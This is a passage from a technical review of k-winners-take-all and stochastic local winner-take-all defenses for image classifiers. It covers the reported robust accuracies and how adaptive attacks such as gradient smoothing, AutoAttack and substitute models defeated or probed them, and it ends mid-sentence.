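In *Resisting Adversarial Attacks by k-Winners-Take-All*, an earlier version of the same paper, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) lowered γ step by step from 0.2 in three architectures and attacked each network with PGD. As γ fell to about 0.1, accuracy under attack rose and clean accuracy barely changed. Below that, both fell steeply. They attributed the peak in accuracy under attack to a trade-off between the two effects. The rough model gives some reason to doubt this, because as γ falls, the swaps become fewer but replace a growing share of the winners, and each one causes a larger jump. A simpler explanation is that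 a network with very few active units is a worse classifier, as the falling clean accuracy shows, so it has fewer correct answers for an attack to change.

### Why training still works

Training also follows gradients, with respect to the weights instead of the picture, and a k-WTA network is discontinuous in its weights too. Xiao and colleagues therefore had to explain why the jumps that stop an attacker don't stop the designer. Their second theorem says that if no two of the training inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ point in the same direction and the layer is wide enough, then with high probability

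$$\mathcal{A}(Wx_i) \cap \mathcal{A}(Wx_j) = \varnothing \quad \text{for all } i \ne j.$$

No unit then wins on two different inputs, so training can adjust the outgoing weights of one input's winning units without changing the answer on any other input. A companion result shows that a network with a single output can therefore produce any desired answers on the training inputs. In the construction, one winning unit for each input has an outgoing weight equal to the desired answer divided by the unit's value on that input, and all other units have outgoing weights of zero.

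This can't describe a real k-WTA network exactly. If every picture uses a tenth of the layer, at most ten pictures can have no winners in common, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures. The formal version of the theorem avoids this limit by fixing k while the layer grows, which drives γ towards zero. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the sets of winners overlap and are only weakly correlated.

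They also have an argument that doesn't need separation. The training loss is a sum over many pictures, and a small update to the weights changes the winners for only a few of them, so the jumps nearly vanish in the total. Their plots of the loss during training are largely smooth. This is probably the better explanation, but it also suggests a weakness in the defense, since an attacker can average over many inputs too, such as slightly different copies of one picture.

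Training converged slowly when γ was 0.2 or below, which Xiao and colleagues attributed to each image using its own sparse subnetwork. They therefore lowered γ gradually. To reach 0.1, they trained at γ = 0.2 for 50 passes through the data, then reduced γ by 0.005 after every two passes. This took 90 passes in all, compared with 80 for the ReLU networks. Networks that reached a low γ this way were more accurate, both on clean images and under attack, than networks that started there. Xiao and colleagues did not use the gradual schedule with adversarial training.

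### Accuracy under white-box attacks

The main experiments replaced ReLU with k-WTA in a ResNet-18 and attacked it within an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031, or about 8/255. PGD took 40 steps of 0.003 from a random start. The other white-box attacks were the momentum iterative method (MIM), which carries part of each step's direction over into the next, and two attacks that look for the smallest perturbation that works, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W). Xiao and colleagues reported these accuracies on CIFAR-10:

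| Training | Activation | Clean | PGD | MIM | C&W | DeepFool | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary | k-WTA, γ = 0.1 | 89.3% | 13.3% | 13.1% | 27.9% | 55.6% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 83.5% | 46.3% | 45.9% | 43.6% | 46.8% | 43.6% |
| Adversarial | k-WTA, γ = 0.1 | 78.9% | 51.4% | 50.7% | 64.4% | 70.4% | 50.7% |
| Adversarial | k-WTA, γ = 0.2 | 81.4% | 48.4% | 47.4% | 52.7% | 66.1% | 47.4% |

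Even on these figures, k-WTA alone was much less effective than adversarial training. It left 13.1% of pictures correctly classified, less than a third of the share for an adversarially trained ReLU network. The earlier version of the paper, which used weaker attacks, had promoted k-WTA more strongly as a faster alternative to adversarial training, which typically takes 10 to 20 times as long as ordinary training. When the attacker could change each pixel value by only one brightness step, a wide ResNet with k-WTA and ordinary training kept 74.6% accuracy, compared with 80.0% for an adversarially trained ReLU network. At eight steps, the figures were 22.5% and 43.1%.

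Combined with adversarial training, k-WTA at γ = 0.1 raised the lowest accuracy by 7.1 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.6 points. Xiao and colleagues saw similar gains with two variants of adversarial training. The lowest accuracy rose from 49.8% to 55.0% with TRADES, which explicitly balances clean accuracy against robustness, and from 41.6% to 49.1% with free adversarial training, a faster method. On every architecture they tried, k-WTA also did better than local winner-take-all, an older rule under which units compete in small groups.

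On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, the perturbation limit was 0.047. With ordinary training, the lowest accuracy under attack rose from 0.0% to 10.2%, and clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points. With adversarial training, the lowest accuracy under attack rose from 42.7% to 56.9%, and clean accuracy fell by 4.3 points.

On the adversarially trained ReLU network, the results of all four attacks were within about three points of each other. On its k-WTA counterpart at γ = 0.1, they were almost 20 points apart, and C&W, the strongest attack on the ReLU network, left 64.4% of pictures correctly classified. If the k-WTA network had fewer adversarial examples nearby, it should have resisted all four attacks to a similar degree. The disagreement fits better with the attacks failing, in different ways, to find adversarial examples that existed. The last column gives the result of the single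 best attack. If different attacks fooled the network on different pictures, counting only the pictures that withstood all of them would give a lower accuracy.

The robust accuracy reported for k-WTA had already dropped between the two versions of the paper. It fell from 73.4% to 56.9% for an adversarially trained k-WTA network on SVHN, and from 66.2% to 52.4% for a DenseNet-121 with k-WTA on CIFAR-10. The ReLU networks used for comparison changed by less than two points. The later evaluation used twice as many PGD steps and took the lowest result from several attacks, but some training settings also changed, so the attacks may not account for the whole drop.

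All these accuracies are only upper bounds on robust accuracy. A defense cannot raise robust accuracy just by making adversarial examples harder to find, so k-WTA, as its designers describe it, could have worked as intended without raising robust accuracy at all.

### Smooth substitutes and black-box attacks

Xiao and colleagues knew that backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) had defeated earlier defenses that tampered with gradients, but they doubted that an attacker could find a smooth substitute for k-WTA. A small change in the winners of an early layer can reorganize the winners in all the later ones, so a substitute with small errors near the cut-off might produce large errors at the output. In the earlier version of their paper, they called a smooth approximation of the network extremely hard, if not impossible, and concluded that k-WTA prevents BPDA attacks. In the published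 version, they say only that they knew of no such approximation.

The argument is weaker than it looks because BPDA uses the substitute only in the backward pass, so the forward pass still selects the correct winners in every layer. Errors can still build up in the backward pass, but the attack needs only a direction that tends to raise the loss, and it can correct errors at the next step.

Xiao and colleagues also considered attackers who don't use k-WTA's gradients, and relied on transfer attacks to test this case. Following earlier work on black-box attacks, they considered the strongest form to be one in which the attacker trains a second copy of the target network from a different random start, builds adversarial examples on the copy, and tries them on the target. They considered attacks that query the target repeatedly less effective than white-box gradient attacks.

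With ordinary training, adversarial examples built on one ReLU network reduced a copy's accuracy to 4.8%, while those built on one k-WTA network reduced its copy's accuracy only to 71.2%. But an attacker who uses a k-WTA copy has to follow its gradients, which the k-WTA design makes unreliable. Examples from a plain ReLU network reduced the k-WTA network's accuracy further, to 61.2%, so using a copy, supposedly the strongest black-box attack, was not the strongest transfer attack tested on this network. With adversarial training, examples from a k-WTA copy were the most effective transfer attack, reducing accuracy to 67.2%, but the best white-box attack reduced it to 50.7%.

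Tramèr and colleagues disputed the premise. A transfer attack is strong only if the substitute closely resembles the target, and two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly internally if they start from different random weights. An attack that queries the target directly avoids this problem, and even one that uses only the final label can match a gradient-based attack if it runs long enough. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) similarly argues that the transfer attack was weak and not adapted to the defense, and that Xiao and colleagues never considered an attacker with both the training data and the ability to query the network.

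The earlier version included one decision-based attack, Boundary Attack++. It left an ordinary k-WTA network with 66.2% accuracy and an ordinary ReLU network with 19.7%. Xiao and colleagues allowed it at most 1,000 queries per image, which was too few, since PGD reduced the same kind of ReLU network to zero accuracy. The published paper omits the test.

The later version of Xiao and colleagues' paper also states that white-box attacks on k-WTA networks were always stronger than black-box ones. That is true of the results it reports, but the earlier version included an exception. An adversarially trained DenseNet-121 with γ = 0.09 kept 66.2% accuracy under white-box PGD but only 58.3% when the examples came from an adversarially trained ReLU network. Xiao and colleagues wrote that this could happen because their method was aimed at gradient-based attacks, and they did not consider it a general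 pattern. By the standard that Carlini and colleagues set out that same year, the stronger black-box result was a sign of faulty gradients.

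## How adaptive attacks broke k-winners-take-all

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues attacked k-WTA as one of thirteen recent defenses, and reduced the ordinary network's accuracy to 0% and the adversarially trained one's to 0.16%. They chose it because its designers had broken the gradients on purpose. Earlier researchers had called broken gradients a fundamental flaw, so a k-WTA network that withstood the attack would have been evidence against that view. Other researchers later attacked adversarially trained k-WTA networks with other methods, which left them with between 8% and 31% accuracy. Most of the difference probably comes from how many times each attacker evaluated the network and whether the attack accounted for the jumps in its output.

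### Warning signs in the original tests

Tramèr and colleagues first read the paper and its source code, looking for reasons why Xiao and colleagues' tests might have missed adversarial examples. Their biggest concern was that Xiao and colleagues had not run score-based or decision-based attacks. The transfer attacks they did run were no substitute. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so such attacks usually can't refute a claim of robustness below roughly 50%, and the claim for the adversarially trained network was almost exactly 50%.

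The white-box attacks also took only 20 to 40 steps, which may be too few to converge. Nobody had repeated them from new starting points, though doing so can often lower the measured accuracy by ten points or more. The paper also had no plot of accuracy against perturbation size. Accuracy should fall to zero as the size limit grows, because an attacker with a large enough limit can replace the whole picture, so a curve that levels off above zero means the attack is failing.

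Another complaint was that two of the attacks, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, look for perturbations with a small ℓ2 norm, while Xiao and colleagues measured accuracy under an ℓ∞ limit. These attacks should have left much higher accuracies than PGD, so it was suspicious that the results were often within a few points of PGD's. The gaps were that small for the adversarially trained ReLU network, but they were 13 points or more for the k-WTA networks with γ = 0.1.

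### A longer attack and a plot of the loss

Tramèr and colleagues tested the released ResNet-18 networks with γ = 0.1, one with ordinary and one with adversarial training, limiting perturbations to ε = 8/255. They first ran plain PGD for 400 steps, ten times as many as in the original evaluation. The loss swung up and down throughout instead of climbing and then leveling off as it does in a successful attack, and PGD seemed to find adversarial examples by chance.

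Because of these swings, they thought k-WTA might even make a network easier to fool. If small changes to a picture make the class scores jump, some of the jumps may lead to a wrong answer, even if an ordinary network would classify the picture correctly and confidently.

They then moved a clean picture slightly in a random direction and plotted the gap between the score of the right class and the next-highest score. The gap stayed roughly constant for a stretch, then jumped to a new level, and this pattern repeated. The whole plot covers changes of at most 0.001 to pixel values that range from 0 to 1. A single PGD step in the original evaluation was 0.003, so each step followed a gradient computed on one plateau and passed over many others.

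The jumps in the plot were also small compared with the gap, which was around 7 to 8, so the network's answer was stable at this scale. Changing it would take a drift over a much longer distance. An attacker therefore needs to know which way the plateaus trend, but can learn little about that from the gradient on any one of them.

### Recovering a slope from a staircase

Tramèr and colleagues give the example of rounding an undefended network's final scores very finely. The rounded scores are constant between rounding steps, so the gradient is zero or undefined everywhere. Rounding removes hardly any adversarial examples, though, and an attacker can still find them by comparing the scores of pictures a little further apart.

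The same thing happens in one dimension with the staircase

$$f(x) = 0.1 \times \lfloor 10x \rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Each tread is 0.1 wide and each riser 0.1 high, so from a distance the staircase looks like a straight line with slope 1. Suppose an attacker at x = 0.55 wants to make f larger. The derivative there is zero, which gives no direction. The attacker can instead evaluate f at equal distances on either side and divide the difference by the distance between the two points:

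| Distance to each side | f on the left | f on the right | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.06 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.67 |
| 0.12 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| 0.22 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.91 |
| 0.42 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

When both points lie on the same flat step, the estimated slope is zero. When they lie just beyond its two ends, the estimate is too large, because the interval includes two full jumps but is barely wider than one step. As the points move farther apart, the estimate settles near 1.

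The attacker can do better by averaging over many random distances, which amounts to finding the slope of a smoothed staircase. If the distances follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the smoothed function is

$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x + \sigma u)\big], \qquad u \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

With σ = 0.05, half the width of a tread, the slope of F is already within 1.5% of 1 everywhere.

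If σ is too large, it blurs the real shape of the loss as well as the steps. The attacker therefore needs a σ well above the width of the plateaus but no larger than the distance over which that shape changes. For k-WTA, a wide range of σ works, since the plateaus are less than 0.001 wide and the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 0.031.

### The final attack

A picture has 3,072 numbers instead of one, so the attacker samples whole patterns of random noise. Tramèr and colleagues describe their method as estimating smoothed gradients by finite differences, that is, from differences between values of the loss. The usual estimator of this kind is

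$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma M} \sum_{j=1}^{M/2} u_j \,\big[L(x + \sigma u_j) - L(x - \sigma u_j)\big], \qquad u_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

Each $u_j$ is a noise pattern with the same dimensions as the image. The attacker compares the loss after adding the pattern to the image with the loss after subtracting it. If adding it gives the higher loss, the pattern counts positively in the sum, and otherwise negatively. The estimate $\hat g$ then replaces the gradient in PGD. Tramèr and colleagues set σ to 8/255, used M = 20,000 perturbations for each estimate, and ran 100 steps.

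M has to be large because the input has many dimensions. A single noise pattern is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so one comparison gives very little information. On a smooth loss, 100 pairs of perturbations would give an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is only about 0.18, where 1 means perfect agreement. With 10,000 pairs, the cosine rises to about 0.87. The jumps add further noise, which also averages out. The attack needs two million evaluations of the network per picture, compared with 40 gradient calculations in the original PGD test.

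The attack lowered the ordinary network's accuracy from the reported 13.1% to 0%, and the adversarially trained network's from 50.0% to 0.16%. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen defenses before publishing. The designers of twelve replied and confirmed that the evaluations were accurate.

k-WTA at γ = 0.1 sets nine-tenths of the activations in each layer to zero, but almost every image still had an adversarial example within the perturbation limit. The sparsity made these examples harder to find without making them noticeably rarer.

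### Why adversarial training stopped working

The 0.16% is more surprising than the 0%, because adversarial training normally gives substantial protection. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with ReLU kept at least 43.6% accuracy under every attack. Replacing ReLU with k-WTA appeared to raise this to about 50%, but actually lowered it to 0.16% under the adaptive attack.

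Adversarial training is only as good as the attack used to generate its training examples, which here was PGD. On a k-WTA network, PGD follows gradients that become inaccurate within a fraction of a step, so the network learns to resist perturbations that are far from the worst. This would explain why adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD from 13.3% to 51.4% but did almost nothing against a better attack. Tramèr and colleagues found several defenses that made adversarial training less robust than it was alone, and gave the same explanation.

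The jumps may also do harm themselves, as Tramèr and colleagues suspected after the 400-step run. The published results don't distinguish between the two explanations. One could test them by training a k-WTA network against the smoothing attack, but 20,000 evaluations for every attack step on every training picture would take an enormous amount of computation. Either way, adversarial training lowers the network's clean accuracy by about ten points and adds almost no robustness.

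### Averaging gradients misses the jumps

The formula that Tramèr and colleagues print for their final attack does not match their description of it. It reads

$$g(x) = \frac{2}{\sigma M} \sum_{j} \big[\nabla_x L(x + \delta_j) + \nabla_x L(x - \delta_j)\big], \qquad \delta_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

which averages gradients at neighbouring pictures and never compares two losses. For a smooth loss this makes little difference, because the average gradient is the gradient of the average. For a loss with jumps the two quantities differ. On the staircase the derivative is zero at every sampled point, so the average is zero however many points the attacker samples.

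It can be worse than zero. Tilt each tread so that it falls by 0.1 from left to right, and raise each riser to 0.2, which leaves the overall slope at 1. The derivative is now −1 on every tread. An attacker who averages gradients walks confidently downhill, while one who compares values 0.22 to each side of x = 0.55 gets an estimate of +0.82. In general, if f jumps by $J_i$ at the point $b_i$,

$$\frac{d}{dx}\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\delta)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[f'(x+\delta)\big] + \sum_i J_i\, \varphi_\sigma(b_i - x),$$

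where $\varphi_\sigma$ is the density of the normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Averaged gradients give only the first term on the right, and finite differences give both.

The printed formula is probably a mistake. Tramèr and colleagues refer to finite differences both when they plan the attack and when they summarise it. The formula also divides by σ, which is necessary for a finite-difference estimate but not for an average of gradients. (PGD uses only the sign of the result, so the extra factor wouldn't change the attack.) *Beware the Black-Box* accepts the formula as printed and describes the attack as a special averaging technique. It adds that Tramèr and colleagues never followed up their own idea of attacking k-WTA through queries.

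The rough model used earlier, a single untrained layer of 65,536 normally distributed values with γ = 0.1, gives an estimate of how much the missing term matters for k-WTA. Units in this model switch on and off at a value of 1.28, and noise with σ = 8/255 moves each value by about 0.06. A unit exactly at the cut-off wins for half of the noise patterns, so averaged gradients give it a weight of 0.5. But raising its value slightly also makes it win more often, and each extra win adds 1.28 to its output. This effect has a weight of about 8. Few units are so close to the cut-off, but over the whole layer, with random outgoing weights, the part of the slope that averaged gradients miss is nearly four times as long as the part they capture. The averaged gradient still has a cosine of about 0.5 with the full slope, so it is a poor but not useless guide.

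A later attack shows what gradient averaging achieves in practice. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, add normally distributed noise to the current picture at every PGD step, compute the gradient at each noisy copy, and follow the average. Expectation over transformation would not help here, because a deterministic k-WTA network gives the same gradient every time for the same picture. They tested a ResNet-18 with k-WTA on CIFAR-10, presumably with adversarial training, since ordinary PGD left it close to 50%:

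| Steps | Ordinary PGD | PGD with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58.0% | 33.1% |
| 100 | 48.2% | 30.7% |

Averaging helped a great deal, but taking ten times as many steps then gained only 2.4 points, as one would expect if the remaining error lies in the direction of the steps rather than their number. The number of noisy copies may also have limited the attack. Eustratiadis and colleagues prove that the sampling error in their estimate of the smoothed loss shrinks as the number of copies grows, but their proof assumes that a small change in the input changes the output by at most a proportional amount. A k-WTA network violates this assumption whenever the winners change.

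They also tried ZOO, a gradient-free attack that estimates the slope by comparing the network's outputs at nearby points. The network kept 70.2% accuracy under this attack, or 64.5% when they added smoothing, so comparing outputs doesn't guarantee a strong attack. ZOO changes individual pixels slightly, and over such short distances it probably measures either a flat plateau or one arbitrary jump, as in the top rows of the staircase table.

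### AutoAttack and the size of the search

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack and ran it on about fifty published models with the same settings for all of them. One was an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 with k-WTA, for which Xiao and colleagues had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. At a limit of 0.031, the four component attacks gave very different results:

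| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 79.3% |
| PGD with automatic step size, standard loss | 40.0% |
| PGD with automatic step size, alternative loss | 32.3% |
| FAB, which seeks the smallest perturbation | 79.3% |
| Square Attack, which uses no gradients | 20.4% |
| All four combined | 18.5% |

FAB found no adversarial examples within the limit. It treats the border between two classes as flat and uses the gradient to estimate the nearest point on it, which fails when the gradient is accurate only in a tiny region. The two versions of PGD did better than the original 40-step attack. They start with steps of twice the limit, which cross many plateaus at once, and halve the step size whenever fewer than three-quarters of recent steps have raised the loss. When the loss swings up and down, this rule probably shortens the steps too early.

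Square Attack changes square patches of the picture at random and keeps a change if it brings the network closer to a mistake. Because it compares the network's outputs across changes about as large as the perturbation limit, it can use sudden jumps in the output as well as gradual changes. The k-WTA network was the only deterministic CIFAR-10 model in the study on which Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks. On typical adversarially trained networks, it left accuracy six to ten points higher than the best gradient attack did. Carlini and colleagues had proposed a rule under which this reversal alone would have marked the k-WTA gradients as faulty.

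In the same study, the stronger test lowered the accuracy of a well-known adversarially trained ReLU network from a reported 47.0% to 44.0%, and that of one trained with TRADES from 56.4% to 53.1%. The k-WTA network's accuracy fell by 33.9 points, to less than half that of either.

Its remaining 18.5% mostly reflects a limited search. AutoAttack allows Square Attack one run of 5,000 queries per picture. When Croce and Hein allowed ten runs of 10,000 queries each, accuracy on 500 pictures fell to 8.0%. Put beside the 2020 attack, the results line up with the number of evaluations:

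| Attack | Network | Evaluations per picture, at most | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, one run | DenseNet-121 | 5,000 | 20.4% |
| Square Attack, ten runs | DenseNet-121 | 100,000 | 8.0% |
| Smoothed finite differences | ResNet-18 | 2,000,000 | 0.16% |

The last row involves a different attack and a different network, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the budget. But accuracy dropped sharply with each twentyfold increase in evaluations, and there is no sign in the figures that the DenseNet's accuracy had stopped falling at 8%. AutoAttack is also the only one of these tests that nobody tuned to k-WTA. It refuted the published claim, but its figure of 18.5% far overstates the network's real robustness.

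### Attacks through a trained substitute

*Beware the Black-Box* tested k-WTA against an attacker who sees only the network's final label for each query. The attacker starts with some or all of the training images and replaces their true labels with the k-WTA network's. The attacker then trains a small ReLU network to reproduce those labels, uses it to generate more images, has the k-WTA network label these too, and repeats the process for four rounds. Finally, the attacker uses ordinary gradient methods to build adversarial examples against the small network and tries them on the k-WTA network.

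The target was a ResNet-56 without adversarial training, and the limit was 0.05 in the ℓ∞ norm, about 13 brightness steps out of 255. With the momentum iterative method, the strongest attack on the undefended network, the accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

| What the attacker has | Undefended network | k-WTA network |
|---|---|---|
| All training pictures with true labels, no queries | 38.4% | 38.5% |
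| 1% of training pictures, with queries | 79.3% | 77.5% |
| 25%, with queries | 59.7% | 33.9% |
| 50%, with queries | 42.6% | 18.5% |
| 75%, with queries | 39.2% | 14.9% |
| 100%, with queries | 25.9% | 13.5% |

k-WTA made no difference against attackers without queries, but the k-WTA network was clearly easier to attack than the undefended one when they had queries and at least a quarter of the training data. *Beware the Black-Box* attributes k-WTA's slightly worse results to lower clean accuracy, caused by differences between two software libraries. This can't be the whole explanation, because the clean accuracies differed by 5.3 points and the gaps in the last four rows range from 12 to 26 points. The jumps may again have contributed, if they make the network's answers easier to change once a picture has moved towards the wrong class.

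The 13.5% is well above the 0% that the 2020 attack reached on an ordinary k-WTA network, even though the perturbations here were larger. The attacker here never measures the target's loss and depends on how closely a much smaller network imitates the target. The two figures are only loosely comparable because the perturbation limits and architectures differ.

The small ReLU network is in effect a smooth approximation of the k-WTA network. Xiao and colleagues had at first called such an approximation extremely hard, if not impossible, to find. The ReLU network only needs to place the borders between classes in roughly the right positions, without reproducing the swaps of winners, and the labels contain enough information for that. Tramèr and colleagues had left a related exercise for readers, which was to find out whether replacing k-WTA with a smooth function inside the network itself would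 let ordinary gradient descent succeed. They also suggested building adversarial examples on a k-WTA network with a larger γ, whose output fluctuates less, and transferring them to the sparser one. A similar attack had broken stochastic activation pruning by using the gradients of the same network without pruning.

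## Stochastic local winner-take-all networks

Stochastic local winner-take-all (LWTA) networks combine the competition of k-WTA with the randomness of stochastic activation pruning. The units of a layer compete in small blocks, and a weighted random draw picks the one unit per block that passes its value on. Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis (2021) reported in *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness* that an adversarially trained network of this kind classified 82.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. The best figure for any other method at the time was about 66%. As of December 2026, nobody outside the group appears to have published an attack that breaks these networks or a test that confirms the result.

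### A lottery in each block

An LWTA layer consists of blocks of U units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, $h_u$, with no ReLU afterwards. The block turns these values into probabilities with the softmax function and draws one winner:

$$P(\text{unit } u \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{h_u}}{\sum_{v=1}^{U} e^{h_v}}, \qquad y_u = \begin{cases} h_u & \text{if unit } u \text{ wins,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

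In older LWTA networks, the unit with the largest value always won. In stochastic LWTA networks, that unit is only the most likely to win, so the same image can take a different path through the network each time.

Take a block of two units with values 2 and 1, and a unit in the next layer that adds the first output and subtracts the second:

| | Unit 1 wins | Unit 2 wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
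| Chance | 0.73 | 0.27 | |
| Output of the block | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (1.46, 0.27) |
| Input to the next unit | 2 | −1 | 1.19 |

Unlike stochastic activation pruning, LWTA doesn't enlarge the survivors, so there is no original network that the average reproduces.

A block's randomness depends on the gap between its units' activations. With a gap of 1, the stronger unit wins 73% of the time, and with a gap of 5, it wins 99.3% of the time. A network with large activations would therefore behave almost like an older LWTA network with fixed winners.

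In a convolutional layer, each block is a group of U feature maps (the grids of values that the layer's filters produce). The maps in a block compete separately at every position, so different maps can win at neighbouring positions. A layer with 160 maps of 32 × 32 values, in blocks of two, makes 81,920 draws every time it processes a picture. *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (Panousis, Chatzis and colleagues, 2021) had used a coarser version, in which one whole map won and the others in its block went to zero everywhere.

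The earlier paper reported its best results with U = 2, which leaves half the units active. This is much less sparse than k-WTA at γ = 0.1, and no sparser than a ReLU layer whose inputs are negative half the time.

### Training through the draw

A draw has no useful derivative, because a small change in $h_u$ usually leaves the winner the same. Panousis and colleagues therefore train with a smooth relaxation known as Gumbel-softmax. It replaces the single winner with fractional shares,

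$$\hat\xi_u = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_u + g_u)/\tau\big)}{\sum_v \exp\big((\log p_v + g_v)/\tau\big)}, \qquad g_u = -\log(-\log V_u),$$

where $p_u$ is the unit's chance of winning, $V_u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and τ is a temperature. Picking the unit with the largest $\log p_u + g_u$ would reproduce the lottery exactly. The relaxation instead divides the block's output between the units, and the division becomes more lopsided as τ falls.

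Suppose the noise favors unit 2 by 0.3 in the example block. At τ = 0.67, a setting from the earlier paper, unit 1 gets a share of 0.74 and unit 2 gets 0.26. At τ = 0.01, unit 1 gets nearly all of it. The training loss also includes a penalty that pulls the winning chances towards an even split, which discourages one unit from always winning a block. At prediction time, the network draws actual winners.

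### The reported accuracies

Panousis and colleagues tested a WideResNet-34, a common architecture in this field, at three widths. They trained all the LWTA networks on PGD examples and took their ReLU figures from earlier work with the same training scheme. The plain PGD attack used 20 steps. The table's last two columns give results for AutoAttack's two PGD variants when the attacker averaged each gradient over 20 draws.

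| Width factor | Clean, ReLU | Clean, LWTA | PGD, ReLU | PGD, LWTA | AutoAttack, LWTA | Averaged PGD, standard loss | Averaged PGD, alternative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.04% | 87.00% | 49.24% | 81.87% | 74.71% | 79.67% | 76.15% |
| 5 | 83.95% | 91.88% | 54.36% | 83.4% | 81.22% | 81.67% | 77.65% |
| 10 | 85.41% | 92.26% | 55.78% | 84.3% | 82.60% | 82.55% | 79.00% |

The best competing defense in their comparison had 65.88% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the top entry that Croce and colleagues listed in 2021 had 66.56%. Both used extra training data and a much larger network. Even the narrowest LWTA network scored at least eight percentage points higher than either, without extra data.

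The clean accuracies are nearly as surprising. Adversarial training normally lowers clean accuracy, yet the widest LWTA network was 6.9 points more accurate on clean images than its ReLU counterpart. LWTA units may reduce the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. It could also be that PGD failed to find damaging perturbations during training, which would make adversarial training much like ordinary training and keep clean accuracy high. The same weakness in PGD would then make the network look robust when tested. The published figures are compatible with both explanations.

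The earlier paper's networks seemed robust without adversarial training. A small CIFAR-10 network with random winners had 86.7% clean accuracy and kept 80.4% under 200 steps of PGD at ε = 0.031, compared with 7.0% for a ReLU network. Training on examples from the fast gradient sign method raised its accuracy under PGD only to 81.2%, even though PGD ran for just 20 steps in that test. The same training raised the ReLU network's accuracy to 20.0%.

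In that paper, a network that also dropped connections at random had 83.0% clean accuracy after adversarial training but 87.0% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. A competent attack can't raise accuracy on the same pictures, because the attacker can always leave a picture unchanged. Nearly all the Carlini–Wagner figures are whole percentages, so the discrepancy may come from testing the attack on a small sample of pictures.

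### Sparsity or randomness

Panousis and colleagues compared random winners with fixed ones on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in four kinds of network. Accuracy under 500 steps of PGD at ε = 0.3 was:

| Network | ReLU | Largest unit always wins | Random winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax output | 8.2% | 30.2% | 90.0% |
| Logistic output | 9.3% | 38.8% | 85.6% |
| Ensemble with logistic outputs | 38.2% | 30.3% | 60.3% |
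| Error-correcting output code | 42.1% | 46.2% | 86.2% |

Most of the high accuracy did not come from sparsity. The LWTA networks with fixed and random winners are equally sparse, but fixed winners changed accuracy by −8 to +30 points relative to ReLU, and drawing the winner at random added another 30 to 60. Randomness elsewhere in the network worked almost as well. The softmax network kept 89.0% accuracy when it had fixed winners but dropped connections at random.

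Random choices can make a network more robust or merely hinder the attack's search for adversarial examples, and the paper's other evidence doesn't show which happened here. Panousis and colleagues plotted the class scores of one CIFAR-10 picture during a PGD attack. In the ReLU network, the scores moved steadily towards a wrong answer. In the LWTA network, they jittered and hardly moved. Panousis and colleagues counted this in the defense's favor, concluding that a gradient-based attacker was "completely obstructed", but a network with masked gradients would produce the same plot.

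They also found that the units' chances of winning were almost the same on clean and attacked images, and inferred that the blocks encode patterns that resist PGD. But those chances would also stay the same if the attack never found an effective direction. A further test used DeepFool to estimate how far images lie from the border between classes and found larger distances with LWTA, but DeepFool also follows gradients.

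### What averaging over 20 draws can show

In the later paper, Panousis and colleagues ran AutoAttack to rule out masked gradients, then added EOT, averaging over 20 draws, and called the resulting loss of robustness negligible. On the widest network, the stronger of the averaged attacks left 79.00% accuracy, 3.6 points below the full AutoAttack without averaging. On the narrowest network, the averaged attacks were less effective than the full AutoAttack, which also includes two other kinds of attack.

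In its favor, the defense gave similar results under every attack. The widest network's accuracy ranged from 79% to 84.3%, whereas the accuracy of an adversarially trained k-WTA network had varied by almost 20 points between attacks. But random draws interfere with all these attacks, including the score-based one, which has to estimate the effect of each change to the image from noisy outputs. Panousis and colleagues used averaging only with the two gradient attacks.

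Averaging can change little because the gradients were already good or because 20 draws were far too few. Suppose the noise in a single draw's gradient is 20 times as large as the true gradient. The cosine similarity between the averaged gradient and the true one is then 0.05 with one draw, 0.22 with 20 and 0.85 with a thousand. An attacker who stopped at 20 might see little improvement and wrongly conclude that averaging doesn't help. *Stochastic Security* reports that attackers commonly use 10 to 30 draws, so Panousis and colleagues followed normal practice. Tramèr and colleagues advise attackers to average until the gradient is stable. Attackers can check this by computing two independent averages and comparing their directions, but the LWTA papers don't report doing so.

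There is also a question of what the attacker averages. Athalye and colleagues justified EOT for random transformations whose probabilities don't depend on the picture. In an LWTA network they do, because changing the picture changes each unit's chance of winning. If ξ stands for all the winners and q for their probabilities, the gradient of the average loss is

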